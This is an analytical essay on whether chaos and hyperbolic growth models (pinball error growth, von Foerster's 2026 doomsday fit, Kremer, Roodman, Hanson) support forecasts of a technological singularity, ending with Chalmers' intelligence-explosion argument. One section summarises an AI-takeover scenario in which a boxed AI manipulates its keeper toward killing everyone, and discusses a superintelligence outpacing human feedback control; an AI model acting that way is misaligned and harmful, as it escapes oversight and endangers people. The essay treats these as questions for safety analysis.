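Long forecasts require extremely precise measurements because the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with precision. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the horizon by the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ.

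*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates how fast small errors grow on a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, each at least L = 5 cm from the next, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d off its intended line. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by at least 2d/R. When it reaches the next disk, it is off its line by at least (2L/R) × d, which is 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

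Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the disk may miss it. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

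AI Impacts takes the width of an atom as the limit of precision for any intelligence, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less exact. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow an initial error about ten million times smaller than an atom. But AI Impacts is right that more intelligence would not help much, because even that precision would raise the number of predictable bounces only from 12 to roughly 22, and nobody knows how to make disks anywhere near smooth enough.

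### Runaway growth without chaos

The simplest equation for runaway growth is

dx/dt = a x^(1+ε)

where x is the size of whatever is growing, and a and ε are positive constants. The percentage growth rate is a x^ε, which rises as x does. (If ε were zero, growth would be exponential.) Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from a starting size x0 gives

x^(−ε) = x0^(−ε) − εat

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time 1/(εa x0^ε), when x becomes infinite. To find out what a measurement error does, change x0 by a small amount dx0, keep the time fixed and see how much x changes:

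dx/x = (dx0/x0) × (x/x0)^ε

The relative error therefore grows in proportion to (x/x0)^ε. It stays constant under exponential growth, like the gap between the savings accounts, but increases without limit as the blow-up date approaches if ε is above zero. Substituting the solution for x shows that, for any such ε, the relative error equals the initial relative error divided by the fraction of the time that is left. It has doubled by the halfway point and is ten times as large when a tenth of the time remains.

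The hyperbolic curve that starts at 100 and blows up in year 50 can serve as an example. Suppose the true starting size was 101:

| Starting size | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | year 50 |
| 101 | 204 | 1,110 | 9,902 | year 49.5 |
| Difference | 2% | 11% | 98% | half a year |

(The rule assumes small errors, so by year 49, when it gives 50%, it is no longer accurate.)

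A forecast of the size in year 49 is nearly useless, but a forecast of the date is still accurate to within half a year. The two curves are the same curve, shifted in time. The quantity that starts at 100 reaches 101 after about half a year, and from then on it repeats what the other did half a year earlier. Forecasts of size fail only because the curve becomes so steep that half a year makes an enormous difference.

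A single smooth, autonomous growth equation cannot be chaotic. "Autonomous" means that the rate of growth depends only on the present size and not on the date. Each size then has exactly one rate of growth, so a quantity that is rising when it passes 500 can never fall back to 500. One run also cannot overtake another, because two runs that had the same size at the same time would have to stay together. In chaotic motion, runs separate and keep returning to the same limited range, which is impossible for a quantity that can only move in one direction.

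Quantities that influence one another smoothly can become chaotic only if there are at least three of them, because two that stay within limits always settle down to rest or to a regular cycle. A single quantity can become chaotic if it responds to its own past after a delay, or changes in steps. Technological progress plausibly has all these features. Research, investment and computing power affect one another, chip factories take years to build, and AI models arrive in generations.

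These features make chaos possible but do not guarantee it. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, combined population, capital and technology in one set of equations and found that together they could reach infinity in finite time even when none would do so alone. The interaction produced runaway growth without requiring chaos. Making growth advance in steps can even remove the singularity. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, studied models in which new things arise by combining old ones. When these models advance in steps, they grow explosively but never reach infinity at a finite date. They do so only when the steps become infinitely small. A defender of the event-horizon argument who adds steps to a runaway equation to get chaos may therefore lose the singularity without getting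 chaos, because a quantity that only rises is not chaotic, even when it rises in steps.

### Chaos at the ceiling

Logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling, is entirely predictable in its smooth version, but the version that advances in steps may not be. Let x be the size as a fraction of the greatest possible size, and let

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When x is small, it multiplies by about r at each step. When x is large, the factor (1 − x) holds it back. If r is between 1 and 3, x settles at a constant level, which acts as the ceiling. Above 3, it swings back and forth between two levels, then four, then eight. For many values of r above about 3.57, it is chaotic. Here are two runs with r = 4, whose starting values differ by 1%:

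| Step | Run starting at 0.0100 | Run starting at 0.0101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.238 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.308 |
| 12 | 0.908 | 0.505 |

The runs rise together for four steps, and the gap between them shrinks from 1% to less than 0.1%. By then, both are far above the level at which they could have held steady, and the next step reduces them to nearly zero. The value left in one run is more than 50% larger than in the other, and by step 10 the two runs' values are unrelated. With r = 2, by contrast, both runs reach 0.500 within nine steps and the initial difference disappears.

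In this model the chaos comes from the ceiling, and a ceiling on technological growth would not guarantee a predictable future. The growth and the crash at step 5 were both easy to forecast, but the predictability of the crash might not be reassuring, since a real population that lost more than 99% of its members could die out.

The model becomes chaotic only if the quantity multiplies by more than 3.57 from one step to the next. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 43 years to do that, so it would have to respond to its ceiling in steps at least that long. Something that doubled every year would multiply by that much in less than two years. This is probably the best argument for a link between acceleration and chaos. If growth speeds up but people take just as long to notice a limit and respond to it, they are more likely to overshoot. The argument requires a limit, so it does not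 apply to growth that runs away to infinity.

In *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth* (1992), the forecaster Theodore Modis and his co-author Alain Debecker look for instability at the start of the S-curve. They explain that the usual derivation of chaos accounts only for instability at the top. Dividing the logistic curve itself into discrete steps also produces fluctuations early on, when a product or a species is beginning to fill its niche. False starts, a steep initial rise and instability at the end can then all belong to a single process. The paper gives industrial examples in which S-shaped growth alternates with periods of chaotic fluctuation.

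If that pattern is general, it is a problem for the event-horizon argument, because growth is erratic before it takes off and after it slows, but fairly orderly while it is rapid. The pattern does fit a different worry, that the period after a boom may be harder to foresee than the boom. The title's "chaoslike" is a sensible word, since fluctuations can look irregular simply because many unrelated events are affecting an industry.

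Other researchers have found chaos in similar equations. *Chaotic Dynamics and Bifurcation in a Macro Model* analyses the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1954 growth model, in which the labour force grows more slowly as output per head falls. The model produces a version of the S-curve in continuous time, but can fluctuate chaotically in discrete time steps. Keepin (1982), in *Chaos in Nonlinear Dynamics and the Logistic Substitution Model*, examined what the same mathematics might mean for a model of how new technologies displace old ones. Both papers deal with constrained growth.

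### Oscillations ahead of a change of regime

Growth might also become less steady near a singularity without becoming chaotic. In *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, Ide and Sornette added a restoring force to the runaway equation, which pulls the quantity back towards a normal level as a spring would. In a stock market, for example, some investors buy because prices are rising, while others sell because prices are too high. The quantity then swings more widely and rapidly until the runaway growth dominates. The model has only two variables, the level and its rate of change, so it cannot be chaotic, and a flat diagram of one against the other shows all its possible behaviour.

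The swings tend towards a pattern that physicists call log-periodic, in which the time remaining shrinks by a constant factor from one peak to the next. If the factor were two, for example, peaks might come 80, 40, 20 and 10 years before the end. This would help a forecaster, who could use the spacing of past peaks to estimate when the process will end. Johansen and Sornette used such oscillations in fits to world population and economic output, and arrived at a date of 2052, give or take ten years. They do not expect anything to become infinite then. They regard singularities as mathematical idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition". (Whether the historical record supports such fits is a separate question.)

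Ide and Sornette's model has something very like Maxwell's watershed. It has an unstable resting point, where the level is normal and nothing is growing. The starting states that lead to a runaway rise and those that lead to a runaway fall form two interleaved bands that spiral around this point. Close to the centre the bands are extremely thin, so an imperceptible nudge can move the system from one to the other and turn an eventual boom into a collapse.

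But this sensitivity is greatest near the resting point, when hardly anything seems to be happening. Once the swings stop and the runaway begins, the system stays in one band and its direction is settled. In this model, therefore, the direction is hardest to foresee long before the singularity and becomes obvious as it approaches. The date can still be hard to estimate. When Ide and Sornette fitted an apparent blow-up date to their own noise-free simulation, they found an "alarmingly strong variation" depending on which stretch of it they used.

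Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, compare a market late in a bubble to a ruler held upright on one finger. Any small disturbance can make it fall, so they see little point in arguing about which one did. They accept that nobody can predict a market in full detail, but write that "predictability creeps back in" at a broader scale. Someone who sees the ruler can safely predict that it will fall without knowing when or in which direction, and that prediction is still useful for avoiding harm. If the superhuman future is like this, people could know they were in danger without being able to describe what would happen.

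### Has anyone measured chaos in technology?

Nobody appears to have measured chaos in technological growth as a whole, or shown that growth becomes more chaotic as it speeds up. In the closest study, *Is small actually big?*, Hung and Tu (2014) looked for signs of chaos in a single industry, using patents on electronic displays from 1976 to 2010. They calculated Lyapunov exponents and the correlation dimension, which indicates how many independent variables a system seems to involve, and compared the results with the pattern of patent citations. They present this as a contribution to a chaotic model of technological change. Even a clear finding of chaos in display patents would be weak evidence about AI, or about what happens near a singularity.

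Such evidence is scarce because Lyapunov exponents are hard to estimate for a growing technology. Researchers usually look for two occasions when a system was in almost the same state, and measure how quickly its behaviour diverged afterwards. Weather often comes close to repeating itself, but a technology that keeps improving never returns to an earlier state, so researchers have to remove the trend first, and the result may depend on how they do it. Random events also make similar histories diverge, and a few decades of records are rarely enough to distinguish their effects from chaos. Estimation would be hardest for runaway growth, which would spend the least time near any given state.

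No direct evidence supports the claim that growth becomes chaotic near a singularity, and the simplest equation that contains a singularity counts against it. The claim could still be true of a world more complicated than that equation, but someone would have to specify which interactions, delays or steps produce the chaos and then show that they exist.

### Would chaos limit a superintelligence?

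Whether or not growth becomes chaotic, some things in the world certainly are, and this limits machines as well as people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) begins with a familiar kind of story, in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories built to kill everyone. AI Impacts considers such a plan impossible for any intelligence, because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

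A cleverer player gains an advantage only where there is room for more skill. Most children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could play it no better than they do. The best human chess players were far from perfect, and machines now play much better than they do. No player, however clever, can predict a pinball's path many bounces ahead. If much of life resembled pinball, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over people than we would expect from its intelligence.

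AI Impacts thinks that human brains may be partly chaotic, like pinball. In neurons that behave chaotically, errors typically multiply by e (about 2.7) in less than a second, and it infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. The formula for the prediction horizon gives a somewhat longer limit of about 21 seconds, if errors take a full second to multiply by e and the initial error is a billionth of what the forecaster can tolerate. That is still far too short for an AI to test a month of conversations on a simulated person before choosing what to say to the real one.

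Chaos makes it harder to manipulate people by simulating their neurons. Fraudsters don't need such simulations, because they know what people in general tend to fall for. AI Impacts grants that a lot of human behaviour is predictable, either because chaos plays no part in it or because the chaos has regular statistics. It suggests that rules of thumb about people may be close to the best that any mind can do. Even then, a superintelligence might have much better rules than we do.

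The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-range goals than for short-range ones, where detailed prediction is still possible. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits where there is chaos, but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people helped by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem chaotic.

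A stronger reply is that chaos did not stop humans from taking over most of the planet from other animals, even though humans cannot predict the weather a month ahead. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding. No one has shown that they have, and people who thought so in earlier centuries would have been badly wrong.

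Statistics also remain predictable in a chaotic system. Someone who knows the starting value of the r = 4 model only to three decimal places cannot predict its value at step 1,000. But for almost every starting value, x is below 0.1 about a fifth of the time, above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, and 0.5 on average. An insurer could use such frequencies to set premiums, but they are less help with a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there is no long run over which a bad result can average out.

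People can control things without predicting them far ahead. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and then aiming for a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought that control usually works this way, since it is foolish to get into a situation that demands genius. Another, replying to the related post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, described intelligence as acting to "funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions". Maxwell had similarly noticed that chemists were less interested in predicting when gun-cotton, an explosive, would go off by itself than in finding a kind that never did.

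Where nobody can avoid the chaos, frequent corrections may be enough to keep a system on course. Suppose that a player could measure the pinball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre before each correction, but the player could control the ball indefinitely without being able to predict its path more than three or four bounces ahead. The same applies to people trying to control AI, so being unable to predict it does not mean they cannot steer it, provided they can observe what is happening and correct it in time.

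The corrections have to come quickly enough. If the player could nudge the ball only after every fourth bounce, the error would grow to more than 6 cm between nudges, and the player would lose control of the ball. A government that takes months to act could steer a process whose errors take years to grow, but not one whose errors grow in days. If a superintelligence thought and acted much faster than people, it could use feedback to steer processes too quick for them, and they would have trouble using feedback to steer it.

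## Does the long record of human growth point to a singularity?

A growth equation can reach infinity at a definite date without any chaos. This matters only if something real has grown that way, and several researchers think humanity has. The most famous of the dates they calculated for infinite growth has just passed.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They began with the usual account of crowding, in which animals compete for food and growth slows as their numbers rise. People, they argued, can communicate and so form coalitions. A large coalition is like a single player in a game against nature, and it may play better the more members it has. The growth rate would then rise with the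 population:

dN/dt = a N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants that have to come from data. This is the runaway equation again, with 1/k in place of ε. Its solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the year and t0 is the year in which N becomes infinite. The three authors fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained t0 = 2026.87, k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion. Because k is almost exactly 1, the population doubles roughly whenever the time left halves.

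The table's estimates up to 1950 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* by the economist Michael Kremer (1993). The later rows use years in which the world's population reached a whole number of billions.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
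| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| 2026 (1 January) | 205 billion | just over 8 billion |

The formula gives a population of about 62 trillion for 12 November 2026, which would leave each person a little over two square metres of land. The paper's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

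The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The day's uneventful passing therefore proves little in itself. But the formula still fails if doomsday is moved to the end of that margin, in 2032, because it would then require about 33 billion people today.

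For decades, the formula seemed to hold when people checked it. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. These checks compared population totals. Comparing growth rates would have shown a much worse fit, because the population grew by about 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, when the formula required more than 2%. The population was already slightly above the formula's curve in 1950, rose further above it in the 1960s and did not fall back to it until the mid-1990s, so anyone who watched only the totals learned many years late that growth had stopped following the formula.

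"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) includes a similarly misleading calculation. It estimates that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and it gives its own margin as about ten years. These margins measure only how tightly the data fix the curve, assuming that the curve continues, though they can look like evidence that knowledge improves as the event approaches. The population growth rate peaked about ten years after the paper was written.

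Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, describes him as a trained magician and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, who wanted humanity to regulate its own numbers. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its larger lesson is that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt. If Rocha is right, the most famous hyperbolic forecast was partly an argument against trusting such forecasts.

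### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalition was more a suggestive image than a theory. Kremer supplied the theory by combining two claims, which Collins (2013) sets out in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*: more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people.

Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that total output is A × N^α, with α between 0 and 1 because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A × N^(α−1).

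1. When technology improves, people have more to eat, and the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence. The population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Each person has some small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, g × N.
3. Putting these together, the population grows at a percentage rate of g/(1−α) × N.

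That is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, and it has a finite-time singularity. The second step depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, unlike food. Every farmer alive can use a better plough design, so a large population gains more from each inventor than a small one does.

Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of history. If the relationship were exact, the last column below, which uses the same population figures, would be constant.

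| Period | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1850–1950 | 0.73% | 0.42% |
| 1950–1999 | 1.79% | 0.46% |
| 1999–2022 | 1.25% | 0.18% |

The fit is only rough, since the last column more than doubles before 1850. Still, the growth rate rose about fortyfold between the first row and the sixth. A theory with one constant accounts for most of that rise, while exponential growth accounts for none of it because it assumes a fixed percentage rate. The pattern no longer holds in the last row.

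A second test compares populations that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the growth curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several populations for about ten thousand years. Kremer's theory implies that the larger groups should have advanced faster, and by about 1500 they had. The Old World was the most technologically advanced and densely settled, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his conclusion that such facts are hard to reconcile with models in which technology advances independently of population. The ordering is striking, but it rests on a handful of cases, and those places also differed in their crops, animals and climate. It supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it doesn't show whether the effect is strong enough to produce a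 singularity.

### When the loop broke

The derivation failed at its first step, which assumes that people have more children when their incomes rise. In the demographic transition, death rates fall as countries develop, the population grows quickly for a while, and then birth rates fall too. Richer parents have fewer children, so income per person can keep rising without the population catching up.

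The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, according to World Bank figures. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that humanity has probably fallen below that level for the first time. The population is still growing because many people are young and people are living longer. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes the decline to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. He finds the decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, so it is no longer confined to rich ones.

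Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by discussing how humanity might hold its numbers steady. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They imagined doing it with a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that might work through laws and heavy taxes on large families. The birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Some governments did use coercion, China's above all, but in most countries parents had fewer children without it.

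This weakens the case for inferring a singularity from the historical curve. Forecasters could not have predicted the change from two thousand years of population totals, because those totals could not show that people would respond to wealth by having smaller families. Knowing why the curve had its shape would have helped them far more than fitting it more exactly.

It does less to undermine the link between people and ideas. Countries kept adding researchers after 1970 by educating more people and employing more of them in science. That can make the number of researchers grow faster than the population for a long time, but not forever, because the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100%.

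### A later date, and a new regime

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed when they predicted a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They put the peak of growth at 2.1% a year in 1970 and interpreted it as the start of the transition. They argue that friction and finite size smooth out a singularity before any real system reaches it. The peak came about 80 years before their date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so they consider the smoothing fairly abrupt and suggest that humanity has already begun the transition to a new regime.

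This reading is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because faster growth after 1970 would have confirmed the approach to a singularity, and slower growth counts as the singularity rounding off. The theory also doesn't predict whether the new regime will be a plateau or a decline. And 4% of recorded history is not short in human terms, since someone born at the 1970 peak would be 82 in 2052.

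The date is also less firm than its margin suggests. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity at 2030, 2040 or 2050, each choice captured the acceleration, though later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries worse. When they let the computer choose the date, without the oscillations they later added to narrow the range, the population data gave 2078 and two American stock indices gave 2067 and 2068. They acknowledge that many solutions fit almost equally well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets visitors adjust von Foerster's curve, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is raised to 1.17. Forty more years of data had moved the best estimate at least 25 years later, as one would expect if the curve was being refitted to a world that no longer followed it.

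They take some comfort from finding the same date in world population and in world economic output, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of the period the output figures are largely rescaled population figures. They come from the economist Bradford DeLong. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) says DeLong built them by combining Kremer's population estimates with figures for income per person from the 19th and 20th centuries.

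Some fits reach back much further than human history. Bellina and colleagues fitted two lists of milestones, including the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the emergence of democracy. They found that the gaps between events shrink towards zero in 2029 on one list and 2027 on the other. But people choose the milestones, and they remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list made in any century would tend to bunch up near its own date.

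### Eras instead of a curve

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate, fitted a different curve to the same record. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) takes DeLong's estimates of world output, which begin in one million BC, extends them back to two million years ago, and fits them with a combination of three exponential curves, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Output grows at a steady percentage rate within each era, and the rate jumps from one era to the next. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming economy about every 900 years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

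Hanson's model has no finite-time singularity, but it suggests that another jump in the growth rate could come. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry, so a third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the record weakly suggested that such an era might begin within a century, and the evidence is indeed weak because the pattern includes only two transitions.

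Johansen and Sornette thank Hanson for giving them the output data, so they fitted a smooth run to infinity to estimates from the same source that he divided into three eras of steady growth. The disagreement matters for the event-horizon argument because the approach to infinity on a hyperbola is visible for centuries and its date can be estimated, whereas steady growth in Hanson's eras gives no sign that a jump is near. A farmer with perfect economic statistics in 1600 might have predicted another 900-year doubling. Hanson's eras therefore support unpredictability better than the hyperbola does, but they make the date of the change unpredictable, not everything about the world afterwards.

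David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to let chance into the curve. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The average tendency in his model is a runaway equation,

dY/dt = s Y^(1+B) + δY

where Y is world product, B controls how far growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and δ allows for steady growth or decay. Random shocks then push the economy off this path, and since a larger economy grows faster, a lucky century can bring the explosion forward and an unlucky one delay it. The result is a range of possible histories in place of a single line. After estimating the constants from the data, Roodman found that half of the simulated futures had reached infinity by 2047.

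A major strength of the model is that it can be tested against history. Roodman compared each historical figure with the range the model predicted. Growth was faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades. Both deviations fit Hanson's jumps at least as well as they fit a gradual acceleration with noise. Roodman interpreted the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He showed that a version of the model with exhaustible natural resources could collapse after its explosion. On this view, centuries of steady growth at today's rate would be historically unusual, even though that seems like the cautious forecast.

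### How much can the early data bear?

All of these exercises rely on estimates for periods when nobody counted. For the year 1, Kremer has 170 million people, Johansen and Sornette start from about 300 million, and von Foerster's formula gives 95 million. If 300 million is right, and so is Kremer's figure of 265 million for the year 1000, the population shrank over the first millennium instead of growing at a slowly accelerating rate. Agreement between published series is little evidence of accuracy, because their figures are copied from one another. DeLong, in a paper on the Equitable Growth website, warns that when estimates resemble those of other authorities, this does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are roughly the same".

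Growth certainly sped up, since no plausible revision of the early data would make ancient growth as fast as that of the 19th century. But those data can't show whether it sped up smoothly or in jumps, and the forecasts depend on which it was.

More direct evidence about ideas is mixed at best. Bellina and colleagues also found that American patents rose very rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards. World population growth was still accelerating then, so on a simple reading of Kremer the growth of ideas should have accelerated too. But patent counts depend heavily on law and custom, and one country's patents are a poor measure of the world's knowledge.

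The infinity also depends on treating growth as continuous. Bellina and colleagues found that it vanishes when their models advance in steps. Suppose that the earlier hyperbolic curve, which starts at 100 and becomes infinite in year 50, grows instead in steps of 25 years, about a human generation, with each step's growth set by the size at its start. It reaches 150 in year 25 and only 263 in year 50, but about 2,450 by year 100 and about 32,000 by year 125. Growth in steps therefore refutes the claim that growth must become infinite by a certain year, but not the claim that it will run away.

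### Turning money into researchers

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) accepts that falling population growth broke the loop and asks whether AI could restore it. Since the transition, a richer world has not produced proportionately more people, and therefore not proportionately more thinkers. The machines of the Industrial Revolution made up for slower population growth in factories, but they didn't produce ideas. If AI can do research, money can buy researchers directly, without population growth. In the version read on the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

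In the new loop, ideas would increase output, more output would provide more computers, and the computers would produce more ideas. This loop doesn't depend on people having children, so the demographic transition can't interrupt it. It would also be quicker, because raising and training a scientist takes about 25 years, while a company with enough chips can start another copy of a program in minutes. In the stepped version of the curve, shorter steps bring growth closer to the smooth hyperbola.

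This is a good reply to the demographic objection because it explains why the acceleration stopped and identifies a specific change that could restart it. AI systems that prove new theorems have made that change much more plausible than it was in 2019. But automated research still might not accelerate itself, since new ideas may get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

But this reply supports only the mechanism. The dates 2026, 2047 and 2052 all come from extending a process in which the thinkers were human beings, who needed food and took a generation to replace themselves. A software feedback loop would start when software became good enough to sustain it, and its speed would depend on chips, electricity and the difficulty of research. Population estimates going back to the time of Christ contain no information about any of these factors.

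## Can AI research feed on itself fast enough to explode?

The case for an explosion in AI research begins with I. J. Good's argument that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a machine more intelligent than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out as premises that people can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

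1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise allows exceptions for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that unthinking evolution produced human intelligence, so people who can think ahead should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether improving the method used to build the first AI would produce more intelligent systems. Some methods can't be extended this way. For example, getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent, and a more exact copy of a human brain is still only a human brain. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can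 improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since today's leading systems come from machine learning, this premise looks more secure than it did in 2010.

### The proportionality thesis

An explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also describes diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains total about 21%, however many generations follow.

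The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for perhaps a hundred steps, for one kind of system that people can build.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. His best answer is that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as the capacity to do science or make weapons. Skill at AI research is now an obvious candidate for that ability, and people can at least try to measure its output.

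Proportionality alone does not guarantee speed, since each generation could be 10% better than the last and take twice as long to arrive. Chalmers adds a separate premise, that the new minds will run on much faster hardware, and he distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked obsolete, computing speed doubles with every two years of work. When machines do that work, each doubling halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years.

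That calculation assumes every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, researchers who were twice as fast would need the same time, and progress would be steady. If each took three times as much, progress would slow, even though every generation of machines was better than the last.

### An equation for research

Economists have an equation for this. Let A be the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and let S be research effort:

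dA/dt = c × S^λ × A^φ

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort helps at any one time, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. In Kremer's theory of population growth, both exponents are 1.

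Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips, so S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c′ × A^(λ+φ)

where c′ is a new constant. Everything then depends on the sum of the two exponents.

| λ + φ | Growth of A | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | infinite at a finite date | shorter than the last |
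| 1 | exponential | always the same |
| between 0 and 1 | a power of time (for 0.5, the square) | longer than the last |
| 0 | linear | twice as long as the last |

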